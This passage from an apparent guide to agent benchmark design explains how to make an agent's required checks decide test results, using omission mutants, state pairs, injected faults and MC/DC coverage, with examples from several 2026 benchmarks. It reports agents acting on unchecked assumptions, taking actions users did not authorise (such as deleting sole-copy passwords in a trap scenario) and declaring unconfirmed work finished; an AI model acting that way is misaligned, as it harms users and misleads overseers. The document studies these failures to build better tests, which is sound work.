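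Testers usually leave equivalent mutants out of the mutation score because no test could detect them. A benchmark should list them and give the reason for each, because the agent's instructions still require those checks. "Three of the four checks are decisive, and one was judged equivalent because the refund tool enforces it" is more informative than a score of 100% on the remaining three.

### Deliberate wrong paths in CoworkerBench

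Some benchmarks already require wrong runs to fail. The largest example here is from Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, which puts an agent in a simulated organisation for a working day. Its 100 tasks have 566 graded requirements, each stating something that the agent must do or must not do. (CoworkerBench calls these "checks", but they are criteria for the grader, while a required check in the sense used here is an action by the agent.)

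Each task comes with a correct run and about seven deliberate wrong paths (690 across all tasks). Before using a task, the designers replay these runs with scripted colleagues. The correct run must meet every requirement, and each wrong path must fail exactly the requirements its author listed. Of the 566 requirements, 92.8% are failed by at least one wrong path. The replays don't show whether a run can fail the other 40 or so.

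In one task, the agent plays a financial analyst whom the head of marketing asks to call a figure on the company dashboard wrong and have it changed before a note goes to the chief executive at 10:00. The colleague who knows how the figure was calculated is in a meeting until 11:00. That colleague's reply shows that the figure is right and covers a broader set of costs. On one of the wrong paths, the analyst answers "Most likely yes" at 9:45 without waiting for the reply, and the grader must fail it. This path is very close to an omission mutant in a task variant that makes the check decisive.

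The 92.8% is the share of requirements that at least one wrong run fails, so it measures whether the grader can reject bad behaviour, not how many checks are decisive. Authors also decided which wrong paths to include, and they may have missed steps that an agent could skip. Omission mutants come from a list of required checks, with one mutant for each, so a forgotten check shows up as a row of zeros. But wrong paths can include mistakes that no deletion would produce, such as promising something to the wrong person.

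Few other benchmarks test their graders this way. Barres and colleagues compared CoworkerBench with 16 others and found that only Terminal-Bench and Gaia2 required wrong runs to fail, in full or in part. τ-bench and τ²-bench had reference runs but no such requirement.

Faults can also be made by altering correct runs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tests its graders by replacing one hidden input with the value from a public example and rerunning the reference workflow. The output has the right format but answers a different problem, much like the output of an agent that assumed a value it should have looked up. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) changes values partway through correct runs on a computer. Its original graders mostly tested whether later results agreed with earlier ones, so a wrong value used consistently could have passed.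 It replaced those tests with comparisons against fixed correct values. A designer who uses omission mutants should check graders for the same weakness, since an agent that assumes a fact usually stays consistent with the assumption.

### Changing the grader or the agent instead

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply mutation to the grader in *VerifierBench*. They alter one test in a benchmark's grading program and require the verdict on at least one sample run to change. If no verdict changes, the sample runs can't show whether that part of the grader works. This was one of six checks in an audit that removed 45 of 267 tasks taken from existing benchmarks. In 35 of the 45, the original grader had counted skipped tests as passes.

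Developers can also mutate the agent to check whether their tests would detect an update that made it worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines such mutations for an agent's prompts, tools, underlying model and context. Each test needs repeated runs because a model may behave differently each time. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario.

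Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied this approach to ten systems whose agents pass work to one another. They made 1,084 mutants by changing which agents could hand over work, which tools they could use, what they were forbidden to do and what their instructions contained. They compared test suites over 29,601 agent runs. The best of three suites modelled on common practice caught 72% of the detectable changes in how the agents worked together, but only 56% of the mutants in which an agent could make a forbidden tool call.

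Removed restrictions were the hardest faults to detect, and the three suites caught only 19% to 28% of them. Agents seldom attempt a forbidden action unprompted, so most tests pass whether or not the restriction is there. A fourth suite, with a prompt aimed at each restriction, caught every detectable removal. That score was guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as detectable only if one of that suite's prompts could expose it.

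In these studies, a surviving mutant reveals a gap in the developer's tests of one system, whereas a surviving omission mutant reveals a gap in the benchmark, which affects every agent that takes it. The remedy is similar because a removed restriction matters only when an agent is pushed towards the forbidden action, and a skipped check matters only when the condition it tests is false.

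## Changing the environment so that a check decides the result

Skipping a check doesn't change the result when the condition being checked is true. The designer therefore builds a variant in which the condition is false and acting without checking does damage that the grader can detect. The customer's request is the same in both versions, so the agent can find out which one it is in only by checking.

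### Building the variant

The designer starts from a version of the task in which every condition is true and the reference procedure passes, then works through seven steps:

1. Choose one required check and write down the condition it reveals.
2. Change the starting state so that this condition is false.
3. Confirm that the conditions behind all the other checks are still true.
4. Repair any records that depend on the changed fact.
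5. Work out the new correct ending from the policy and write the matching target state.
6. Run the reference procedure and confirm that it passes, which proves that the agent's tools can reach the new ending.
7. Run the omission mutant for the chosen check and confirm that it fails.

Step 3 prevents masking. Step 4 matters because an agent that finds two contradictory records has good reason to stop, whichever check it skipped. Steps 6 and 7 test the two halves of the definition of a decisive check. If the reference procedure fails, the target state is wrong or the agent lacks a tool it needs. If the mutant passes, comparing its tool calls with those in the reference run shows what to change.

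### An order the shop has already refunded

The refund desk variants made three of the four checks decide the result, but none did so for the fourth, the check for an earlier refund. The designer can fix this using the valid order for a lamp that the customer bought 12 days ago for $80.

The condition is that the shop has not refunded the order. The designer makes this false by adding an $80 refund, dated five days ago, to the refund record. The other three conditions remain true because the order still belongs to the customer, is inside the 30-day window and is for a refundable lamp.

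Records that depend on the refund should agree with it. If the shop's database also has a payments ledger, the ledger should show $80 going out on the same date. Many shops also mark a refunded order as "refunded" in the order record, which the agent opens anyway to check the owner and the date. A real agent could then notice the earlier refund without opening the refund record. The scripted mutant would miss it, since it reads only the fields its script uses, and the designer would wrongly conclude that real agents need the separate lookup. If the live order record has such a field, the benchmark should keep it and count reading it as making the check. Otherwise, the designer should leave it out.

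The simulated customer might also leak the answer. If the agent asks whether the shop has already paid, a language model playing the customer without guidance may invent a reply. The designer can give the customer the same reply in both versions, such as "I don't remember", so that the agent still has to check.

Under the policy, the agent should now pay nothing and hand the case to a human. The target state should contain the old refund, no new one, and a record of the handover. If it required only that no new refund appear, an agent that did nothing would pass.

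The designer then runs the reference procedure, which makes all four checks, finds the earlier refund and hands the case over. This run can expose practical problems, such as a handover form that requires a reason code but has none for duplicate refunds. Finally, the designer runs the omission mutant, which makes only the other three checks, finds nothing wrong and pays another $80, leaving two refunds on one order and no handover. The mutant fails, so the check is decisive. All four checks at the desk are now decisive in at least one variant.

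Running the mutants for the other three checks on this order is also useful. They still read the refund record, so they should hand the case over and pass. If one fails, the designer has probably changed something else by accident.

### Tools have to allow the wrong action

The mutant fails only because the refund tool pays the second $80 refund. Mohammadi's tool, though otherwise permissive, would reject that refund, and a mutant that escalated after the error would leave the database in the same state as the reference run. To make the check decide the result with that tool under outcome grading, the designer would have to remove the guard that rejects the second refund.

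Removing the guard makes sense only if the live tool doesn't have one. If it does, the designer can keep the guard and either list the check as one the tool enforces or count the rejected payment as a failure, which requires a grader that reads the trajectory.

*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes examples with and without such a guard. Its agents transfer, rent out and buy non-fungible tokens (NFTs) on a private test blockchain. An NFT is a blockchain entry that records who owns a unique item. One rule is that an agent may sign transactions only from its assigned accounts. All 15 models kept this rule in every graded run, but the tools reject any other account, so the perfect record is no evidence that the agents would have kept the rule without that restriction.

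Rentals in one of the tasks have no such guard. The user wants to let Bob use a token for three days, but Dave is already renting it, so the agent should ask before ending Dave's rental. Claude Haiku 5.5 looked up the token's owner but not its current renter, and granted Bob the right to use it. The contract (the program that controls the token) accepted the change and overwrote Dave's rental, so the run failed. If the contract had rejected a second renter, the error would have alerted Haiku, which could still have asked the user and passed.

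*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a travel task that deliberately lets an agent break a rule. The rules forbid first-class tickets, but the booking tool sells them, and one cheap first-class fare meets the time limit and the budget. A scripted run that buys this fare must fail, and only for breaking the first-class rule. The paper lists as a limitation that the tool for changing an existing ticket rejects first class, because no agent can break the rule that way.

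### State pairs in NFTBench

The original task and its new variant form a state pair, which means they have the same instruction but their starting states differ in one fact. NFTBench has 231 such pairs among its 376 synthetic tasks. Another 134 tasks use the code of real contracts and have no certified pairs. In every task, the agent can complete the request, declare it impossible or ask the user a question, and a program grades the whole trajectory by replaying it.

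In one pair, a user, Alice, wants to put NFT #7 into the account attached to NFT #9 and still control both tokens. Whoever holds NFT #9 controls the account attached to it. If Alice holds NFT #9, the agent should make the transfer. If Dave holds it, the transfer would put NFT #7 under Dave's control, so the agent should stop. The agent can distinguish the two cases with one lookup of the owner of NFT #9.

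NFTBench's instruction doesn't tell the agent to look up who holds NFT #9. The agent has to work out that keeping control depends on this, whereas the refund desk's policy lists its checks. A failure on NFTBench can therefore mean that the agent didn't realise it needed a check, rather than that it ignored an instruction to make one.

Wang and colleagues certify a pair only if it passes three tests:

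- **Isolation:** the two starting states differ in exactly the declared fact.
- **Swapped runs:** the reference run for each side fails on the other side.
- **Combined runs:** playing the two reference runs back to back, in either order, fails on at least one side.

The last test rules out a shortcut that swapping alone would miss. Suppose the user wants nobody else to be able to transfer a token. Bob has permission to transfer it on one side of the pair, and Carol does on the other. Each reference run revokes only the permission on its own side, so it fails on the other side. But an agent could revoke both permissions and pass on both sides without looking up who had one. The combined runs would reveal this, and the pair would not qualify.

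Most variants of the task that Wang and colleagues use as their main example failed these tests. The user wants to transfer NFT #70 to Bob but keep the 50 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) in the token's attached account. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the agent can't withdraw the money, so it should leave the token where it is. The designers also tried variants that changed whether the account existed and whether it contained other NFTs. Only the locked and unlocked versions qualified as a pair. Each of the other variants either changed more than one fact or allowed one fixed sequence of actions to succeed in both versions.

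A fixed sequence has only one ending, so it can't pass both sides of a pair if the agent should complete the request on one side and stop on the other. The replay tests therefore matter most when the agent should complete the request on both sides. This may explain some of the rejections, because an extra item in the account would often leave the transfer possible. In 220 of the 231 certified pairs, the two sides have different correct endings, so an agent that chooses its ending from the instruction alone must fail at least one side.

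Certification does not prove that a particular lookup is necessary. With the locked account, an agent could skip checking the lock status, try to withdraw the money and stop when the transaction fails. The failed transaction would change nothing, so the run could still pass. An omission mutant reveals this problem only if its script stops at the error, because the mutant then passes without the lookup. If the script ignores the error and transfers the token, the mutant fails and the lookup looks necessary. Designers should script mutants to respond realistically to errors, or they may overestimate how many checks are decisive.

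Replay also can't show whether the designer chose the right final state. A reviewer who examined all 213 test tasks raised concerns about 54 of them. The reviewer's notes show that 40 were resolved by checking the contract code. A second reviewer looked at the remaining 14, along with the tasks that called for a question, and an author decided the last five disputes without changing any answers. In two of these five, the user wanted a permission revoked and transfers left locked. The reference run briefly unlocked transfers, revoked the permission and locked them again. The second reviewer objected, but the author ruled that transfers only had to be locked at the end. An agent that read the instruction more strictly would have stopped and failed the task.

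### Paired success

Paired success is the share of state pairs in which the agent passes both sides. For a set of pairs $P$,

$$\text{paired success}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P} g(a)\,g(b)$$

where $g(a)$ and $g(b)$ are 1 if the agent passes that side and 0 if it fails. An agent that always assumes the condition is true could pass half of all the sides, but it would score zero on pairs with different correct endings. An agent that always refuses would also score zero.

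NFTBench's test set has 45 certified state pairs. In 27 of them, the agent should complete the request in one state and declare it impossible in the other. In ten, it should complete the request in one state and ask a question in the other, and in six it should stop in one and ask a question in the other. In the last two, it should complete the request in both states, but by different steps. The 15 models' scores ranged from one pair to 42.

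The table gives results for seven of them. The counts for one side and neither side follow from the reported number of full pairs and the success rate on single sides, $s$. The last column shows $s^2$, the paired success rate that would result if passing one side were independent of passing the other.

| Model | Both sides | One side only | Neither side | Paired success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
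| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42 | 3 | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 6 | 2 | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 30 | 14 | 1 | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 18 | 3 | 53% | 54% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 Flash | 15 | 26 | 4 | 33% | 39% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 11 | 26 | 8 | 24% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 1 | 20 | 24 | 2% | 6% |

Paired scores separate the models much more than single-side scores. Gemini passed 73% of individual sides but only 53% of pairs, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 97% and 93%. For all 15 models, paired success was within 5.4 percentage points of what it would be if passing one side were independent of passing the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that low paired success mostly reflects low success on individual sides.

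That result might seem to rule out habitual skipping of checks, but it doesn't. Suppose an agent skips the decisive check in a share $k$ of the pairs, passing one side of each, and handles all the others perfectly. Its single-side success is $1-k/2$ and its paired success is $1-k$. The figure for independent sides is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{2}\right)^2 = 1-k+\frac{k^2}{4}$$

so the gap is only $k^2/4$. An agent that skipped the check in 40% of the pairs would fall just four points below the independent figure. Differences in difficulty could hide even that, because if some pairs are easy on both sides and others are hard on both, paired success rises.

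The number of pairs with only one side passed doesn't show whether the agent skipped the lookup either. DeepSeek passed one side in 14 of the 15 pairs it failed. Skipping would produce that pattern, but occasional unrelated mistakes would produce much the same one, so someone has to read the trajectories to find out. The counts are also less precise than they appear, because the 45 pairs draw on only 59 tasks and each model attempted each task once.

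### Scripted profiles in OverEager-Gen

A designer can also test a scenario with several scripted agents that differ in how careful they are. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in OverEager-Gen, a system for building scenarios in which a coding agent might do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user wants a folder tidied up that contains temporary files and the only copy of some production passwords. The agent completes the task by deleting the temporary files, but if it deletes the passwords, it sets off a trap, a grader rule that detects actions the user didn't authorise.

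Before admitting a scenario, the system runs a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script on it. Let $T_c$, $T_m$ and $T_o$ be the sets of traps that the three scripts set off. The scenario qualifies only if

$$T_c \subseteq T_m \subseteq T_o \quad\text{and}\quad T_c \neq T_o$$

The moderate script must set off every trap that the cautious script does, and the overeager script must set off every trap that the moderate script does. The overeager script must also set off at least one trap that the cautious script does not, but the moderate script may match either of the others. Separate tests confirm that an agent can complete the task without setting off any trap and that it can reach each trap through permitted actions.

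Qu and colleagues describe another cleanup task with two traps, one triggered by deleting old project files and the other by deleting old scripts. The cautious script lists the folder, removes only temporary files, and triggers neither trap. The moderate script also deletes an old database file, which triggers the first trap. The overeager script deletes both folders and triggers both traps, so the scenario qualifies.

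Comparing scripted profiles is a weaker test than running one omission mutant per check. At the refund desk, the cautious script would make all four checks and the overeager script would make none. If the order were too old, the two scripts would get different results and the scenario would qualify, even though an agent could skip the other three checks without failing. Omission mutants, which each skip one check, would show which checks affect the result.

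The profile test rejected none of the 505 candidates that the system generated from 101 hand-written scenarios. The system discarded only five candidates, all of them duplicates. The hand-written scenarios already contained tempting wrong actions, and the system's changes evidently preserved those actions. The test would be more useful for scenarios from a less controlled source.

A scenario that separates scripts also may not separate real agents. In one full repetition of the benchmark, none of the four coding products tested set off a trap in four of the 24 scenario categories, including one on misuse of administrator rights. Perhaps the agents were careful in those cases, or the scenarios didn't tempt them. Omission mutants have the same limitation, since they show that skipping a check would change the result but not that any agent will skip it.

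### Checks made after an action

Some required checks test whether an earlier action worked. The refund policy might require the agent to open the refund record after paying to confirm the payment is there. In most test environments every accepted call works, so skipping this check never changes the result. The designer can make skipping it change the result by injecting a fault, a deliberate failure in a tool or its reply.

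The seven steps still apply, but the changed fact is now an event during the run. For example, the refund tool might accept the first request but record nothing. The reference procedure checks the refund record, finds no payment, submits the refund again and confirms that it was recorded. The omission mutant skips the check and tells the customer that the money is on its way, so the run fails because the refund is missing. The fault should occur only once, because the reference procedure couldn't complete the refund if the tool never worked.

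A benchmark can also use the opposite fault, in which the tool pays the $80 but returns a timeout. An agent that assumes the payment failed will pay again, and the customer will get $160 unless the tool blocks duplicates, as Gupta's test system does.

NFTBench has both kinds of fault. In its 26 synthetic tasks with execution faults, some transactions disappear after the agent submits them, and others go through but leave no receipt, the blockchain's normal confirmation. Some lookups also return errors. The agent has to work out what happened from other evidence, such as account balances and event logs. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for these tasks, so their results don't show how often agents confirm that a transaction worked.

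Other NFTBench tasks change a fact after the agent has checked it. In one, a user wants to buy a token with at least one use left and expects to pay 95 USDC. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed that one use remained and authorised the marketplace to take the money. The environment then had the seller use up the token and another party disable recharging. Opus bought the token without checking again. It then declared the request impossible and reported that it hadn't repeated the check. The run failed because the user had already paid for a useless token. If the seller hadn't used up the token, the same steps would have bought what the user wanted.

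The environment scheduled the change to follow the agent's first transaction, so an earlier lookup could not have revealed it. The result therefore depends on a second check immediately before the purchase. A designer who wants to test such a check should tie the change to an action the agent takes, because a change at a fixed time might come before the first check in a slow run and after the purchase in a fast one.

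### Inconclusive replies in AGIBenchmark

AGIBenchmark tests confirmation more systematically by running each task in two versions. It has 24 tasks, including travel, customer service, finance and software work. In 12 of them the agent has to change something, for example by booking a train or submitting a refund. The first call to one chosen tool returns the same reply in both versions, with a status such as "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed, but the action has taken effect in only one of them. Later calls to that tool work normally, and another tool shows the true state.

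| What the agent does next | The train booking went through | The train booking did not go through |
|---|---|---|
| Books again without looking | Fails, with two tickets | Can pass |
| Finishes without looking | Can pass | Fails, with no ticket |
| Looks up the bookings, then decides | Can pass | Can pass |

Each version on its own leaves one careless habit undetected, so the two are used as a state pair that differs only in whether the action took effect. An automated test compares everything the agent can see in the two versions, up to and including the inconclusive reply, to make sure that nothing reveals whether the action took effect.

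Zhu and colleagues used scripts to confirm that the check decides the result. The reference run had to pass in both versions of each of the 12 tasks. A script that repeated the action without looking had to fail in the version where the action had worked, and one that finished without looking had to fail in the version where it hadn't. Both scripts are omission mutants for a check after an action. The first proceeds as if the check had failed, and the second as if it had passed. They belong to a set of 147 deliberately wrong runs, each designed to test a particular part of the grading.

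Fifteen open-weight models attempted each task once in each version. They had completed 70 of 180 runs on the same tasks with ordinary replies. With inconclusive replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the action had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. A benchmark that included only tasks where the action had taken effect would have shown almost no difference between ordinary and inconclusive replies.

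The two strongest models, Gemma 4 31B and a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when replies were ordinary. When replies were inconclusive, Gemma completed 12 of 24 runs and Qwen completed 11. An otherwise capable agent that always assumed the action had worked would score about the same.

The logs support this explanation. The inconclusive reply appeared in 310 runs. In 63 of them (20%), the agent checked whether the action had worked before trying it again. In 12 it tried again first, and in 235 (76%) it did neither. In 214 of those 235, it went on to submit its work as finished. Among the 235, the agent reached the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the action had worked and in none of the 116 runs of the other version, where it had failed. The 52 successes look like competent work, but the agent skipped the check in those runs too.

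The researchers added this classification after seeing the results, and a successful lookup in the log doesn't prove that the agent understood what it found. None of the models was larger than 35 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current agents. Zhu and colleagues also kept the 50 runs in which the inconclusive reply never appeared, usually because the agent hadn't called the chosen tool. Dropping them would have meant comparing the models on different sets of tasks. Designers should also keep such runs, and report how often the reply appeared so that readers can distinguish agents that handled it badly from agents that never reached it.

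### Agents that check and still miss the error

A failed run in a fault task does not prove that the agent skipped the confirmation. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that type commands into a computer, using 89 tasks from TerminalBench2.1 with three runs per task. They injected no faults, so the agents were dealing with their own mistakes.

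Three judge models marked where each run first had a complete solution and classified the agent's next checks. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the official grader to compare the agent's finding with the true result. Agents checked their work in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution. Their checks exposed an error in only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they exposed. Multiplying the two rates suggests that agents found and repaired roughly three in ten wrong solutions.

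When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. Passing was much weaker evidence, since only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks were correct. A benchmark that graded only the result would not distinguish most of these failures from failures by agents that never checked.

The high rate of checking contrasts with AGIBenchmark, where agents looked up the state of an uncertain action first in only a fifth of the runs. Luo and colleagues counted any inspection that tested part of the result, even listing a file to see that it existed, while AGIBenchmark counted only lookups of the particular action in doubt. The models and tasks also differed. All ten terminal agents used the same software, Terminus-2. Its basic prompt doesn't tell agents to verify their work, but other software could still produce a different rate.

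A designer can reduce the confusion between skipping a check and failing after making it by choosing faults that the check reveals plainly and the agent can repair in one step. A missing refund works well because the refund record is empty and the agent can fix the problem by issuing the refund again. A subtle error in a long program is a poor choice, since an agent might run the required test and still not find the bug. Recording whether the agent made the check, alongside the grade, lets the designer distinguish agents that skipped it from those that failed to act on what they found.

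## Choosing a sufficient set of variants

A state pair can make one check decide the result, but a policy may contain dozens of conditions, and each new condition doubles the number of possible starting states. The refund desk's four conditions allow 16. Testing every state would take many agent runs, since each variant needs its own, and most of the extra variants would expose no further skipped checks. Software testers have the same problem with programs that branch on many conditions, and they decide how many tests are enough by using coverage criteria, which specify what a set of tests must include.

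The table lists four criteria from weakest to strongest and applies each to the refund desk. It assumes a grader that compares final databases and a refund tool that pays whenever the agent calls it.

| Criterion | Smallest set at the refund desk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule is relevant to some task | 1 variant: the valid lamp order | An agent that skips every check |
| Some task violates each rule | 1 variant: an order with all four defects | An agent that makes only one of the four checks |
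| Each condition changes the decision on its own | 5 variants: the valid order and four orders with one defect each | An agent that stops at the first defect when the policy requires a full list |
| Every combination or path occurs | 16 combinations, or one variant for each route through the procedure | Combinations miss checks made in the wrong order, and paths miss anything the grader doesn't examine |

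### Relevant rules and violated rules

All four rules apply to the valid lamp order, yet an agent can ignore them all and pass. Koren and colleagues similarly argue that relevance is not very informative about a customer-service benchmark, because most of the policy applies to nearly every task and almost any benchmark would score close to 100%.

Relevance is harder to achieve when the instructions cover many different jobs. Some agents load skills, which are documents of reusable instructions for work such as editing spreadsheets or reading PDFs. A single task may use only a small part of a skill. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, rewrote these documents as constraints of the form "When X, the agent shall do Y". For example, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas. A run covers this constraint if the agent adds calculated values, and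 passes it if the agent uses formulas to do so.

Tan and colleagues applied this to runs by five agent-model combinations on SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills. The runs covered only 39% to 46% of the constraints on average, so they gave no evidence about whether agents follow the rest. A judge model labelled whether each run covered a constraint, and its labels matched people's in 89% of sampled cases.

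A test can also cover an instruction without detecting a mistake in following it. The same gap appears in ordinary code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the harnesses of ten open-source agents. A harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and manages its memory. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output, but detected only 34% of the mutants, which are copies of that code with a small deliberate change. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, the figures were 45% and 24%.

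Koren and colleagues therefore divide the policy into items and use their judge models' lists of the items that each task violates. Their coverage score is

$$\text{violation coverage}=\frac{\text{number of items that at least three tasks violate}}{\text{number of items in the policy}}$$

The 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench scored 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. An item needs three violations to count, so the share of items that at least one task violates may be higher. The score also leaves out many required checks. The judge's instructions exclude most rules about the agent's own conduct, as well as rules on authentication and confirmation unless the user in the scenario withholds information or gives something false. A benchmark could therefore score well without any task in which skipping the identity check changes the result.

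A benchmark can have 100% violation coverage without making any check decisive. Suppose an order for a final-sale lamp belongs to another customer, is 45 days old and has already been refunded. Three tasks built on this order would violate each of the four rules three times. But an agent that makes any one of the four checks finds a violation and declines, so every omission mutant passes and the share of decisive checks is zero.

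Koren and colleagues also treat more violations per task as a sign of a more demanding benchmark. Their best synthetic benchmarks average 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task, well above τ³-bench's airline tasks. But more violations can make skipped checks harder to detect, because violations that affect the same decision mask one another. A task with two separate requests avoids this if each request violates only one rule.

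The synthetic tasks came from a generator that Levi and Kadar (2025) describe in *IntellAgent*. A language model extracts the rules from the policy, rates each one's difficulty, and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The rules and scores form a weighted graph. The generator picks a target difficulty and a random starting rule, then moves from rule to rule, favouring likely pairs, until the total difficulty exceeds the target. In one example, it starts with the rule against adding travel insurance while changing a reservation, moves to the rule requiring the agent to first obtain the user and reservation numbers, and ends with a rule on cancelling trips. A model then writes a customer request and a starting database to fit the selected rules.

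Every rule is equally likely to be the starting point, so a large enough set of tasks will include all of them. After each conversation, another model lists the rules that the conversation tested and those that the agent broke. However, the generator chooses rules that plausibly occur together, and the procedure never changes one condition while holding the others fixed. Levi and Kadar found that six models ranked in almost the same order on their airline tasks as on τ-bench's. This supports using the generator to compare models, but it doesn't show which checks affect the score.

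### Modified condition/decision coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), best known from aviation, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1994 paper by Chilenski and Miller for the criterion and explains that vendors must demonstrate MC/DC to get highly critical avionics software certified. The requirement applies to level A software, the most critical class in the aviation guidance DO-178B. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives five steps a certification authority can use to assess a vendor's MC/DC claim without a coverage tool.

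Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers considered the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet and far too expensive. For an agent benchmark, though, the alternative is often a much larger set of combinations or a set that leaves checks untested.

The strictest common form is unique-cause MC/DC, which Lee and Nam (2025) define in *EQ-Robin* using independence pairs. Let $F$ be the decision and let $x$ and $y$ be two tests, each a list of conditions with 1 for true and 0 for false. They form an independence pair for condition $i$ if

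$$x_i \neq y_i,\qquad x_j = y_j \text{ for every } j \neq i,\qquad F(x)\neq F(y)$$

In an independence pair, only one condition changes, and the decision changes with it. A set of tests meets the criterion if it contains an independence pair for every condition. In an agent benchmark, the pair consists of one state in which the agent should act and one in which it should decline.

At the refund desk, let $I$ mean that the customer owns the order, $W$ that it is within the window, $T$ that the item is of a refundable type, and $N$ that no refund has been paid. The agent should pay only if all four hold:

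$$F = I \land W \land T \land N$$

To show that ownership matters, the designer needs two orders that differ only in $I$ and have different correct decisions. If $W$, $T$ or $N$ is false, the agent should decline both orders, so all three must be true. The only possible pair is therefore the valid order and the same order under another customer's name. The same reasoning gives one possible pair for each of the other conditions.

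| Variant | $I$ | $W$ | $T$ | $N$ | Correct decision | Completes the pair for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid lamp order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refund | All four conditions |
| Another customer's order | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Decline | Ownership |
| Order 45 days old | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Decline | Window |
| Final-sale item | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Decline | Refundable item |
| Order already refunded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Decline | No earlier refund |

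The valid order belongs to all four pairs, so the set needs only five variants: the valid order and four orders with one defect each. The other 11 combinations have two or more defects (six have two, four have three and one has all four). They can't expose any more skipped checks, because an agent that skips several checks and assumes they passed already fails the single-defect order for each one. Orders with several defects become useful if the policy requires something extra in those cases, such as a handover note that lists every reason for declining.

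No smaller set can meet the criterion. If each variant is a dot, and each condition is a line joining the two variants in its independence pair, the lines can't form a closed loop. Going round a loop returns to the starting state, so any condition that changes along the way must change back, which would take a second line for that condition. Each condition has only one. Joining dots with $n$ lines and no loops takes at least $n+1$ dots, so ten conditions need at least 11 variants out of 1,024 combinations. Lee and Nam use a method that always reaches this minimum when each condition appears only once in the formula and every test is possible.

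### Adding a manager's override

Policies often include exceptions. Suppose a manager can approve a refund on a late order, and let $M$ mean that the order record contains such an override. Leaving out the item type and earlier refunds for now, the agent should pay if

$$F = I \land (W \lor M)$$

The three conditions, written in the order $(I, W, M)$, allow eight combinations. The window matters only if the customer owns the order and there is no override, so its pair must be $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$. The override matters only if the customer owns the order and it is late, so its pair must be $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$. These pairs share $(1,0,0)$, so together they use three variants. Adding $(0,1,0)$, which forms the ownership pair with $(1,1,0)$, brings the total to four, the minimum for three conditions.

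The next table shows what happens in each variant if the agent skips a check. The override has two columns because an agent that doesn't look for one could assume either answer.

| Variant | Correct decision | Skips ownership | Skips window, assumes in time | Skips override, assumes there is one | Skips override, assumes there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own order, recent, no override | Refund | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
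| Own order, late, no override | Decline | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Own order, late, with override | Refund | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Another customer's order, recent, no override | Decline | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The third row shows how an override hides a skipped window check. The order is late, but the override means the agent should still pay, so an agent that never reads the date gets the right result. If a benchmark's only late order has an override, it seems to test the window check but doesn't. An agent that skips the check gets the wrong result on the late order with no override.

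The late order with an override is still needed because it is the only variant that catches an agent that declines every late order without checking for an override. If the set contained only invalid orders and one recent valid order, that agent would pass every variant but deny refunds to real customers who have a manager's approval.

A correct agent may also make different checks in different variants. If the order is recent, the agent has no reason to look for an override unless the instructions require it. A grader that required all three checks in every run would fail a correct agent on the first variant.

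Restoring the conditions for item type and earlier refunds gives $I \land (W \lor M) \land T \land N$. The designer needs only two more variants, a recent final-sale order and a recent order that the shop has already refunded, which brings the total to six of the 32 combinations.

### Conditions that cannot vary independently

Some independence pairs are impossible because one condition depends on another. Suppose the shop's payment provider can reverse a charge only within 60 days, and the policy tells the agent to confirm that reversal is still possible. Without overrides, any order too old to reverse is also outside the 30-day window, so if an agent checks the window, skipping the reversal check doesn't change the result in any variant.

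If the policy allows overrides, however, the designer can compare an order that is 45 days old with one that is 75 days old, both with a manager's override. Both are outside the window, so the only condition that differs is whether the provider can reverse the charge. An agent that skips this check would promise or attempt an impossible refund on the older order. Because a policy change can make a redundant check decisive, the designer should work out the pairs again whenever the policy changes.

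Sometimes a set fails only because the designer chose an impossible variant when a possible one was available. In Lee and Nam's example, a minimal set of six tests covers five conditions, one of which has only one independence pair. If a safety rule or physical limit excludes one test in that pair, the set no longer shows that the condition matters. Their tool, EQ-Robin, rearranges the formula into equivalent forms, builds a minimal set from each and keeps the first one whose tests are all possible. If it finds none, it keeps the best available set and adds tests to restore as many pairs as it can.

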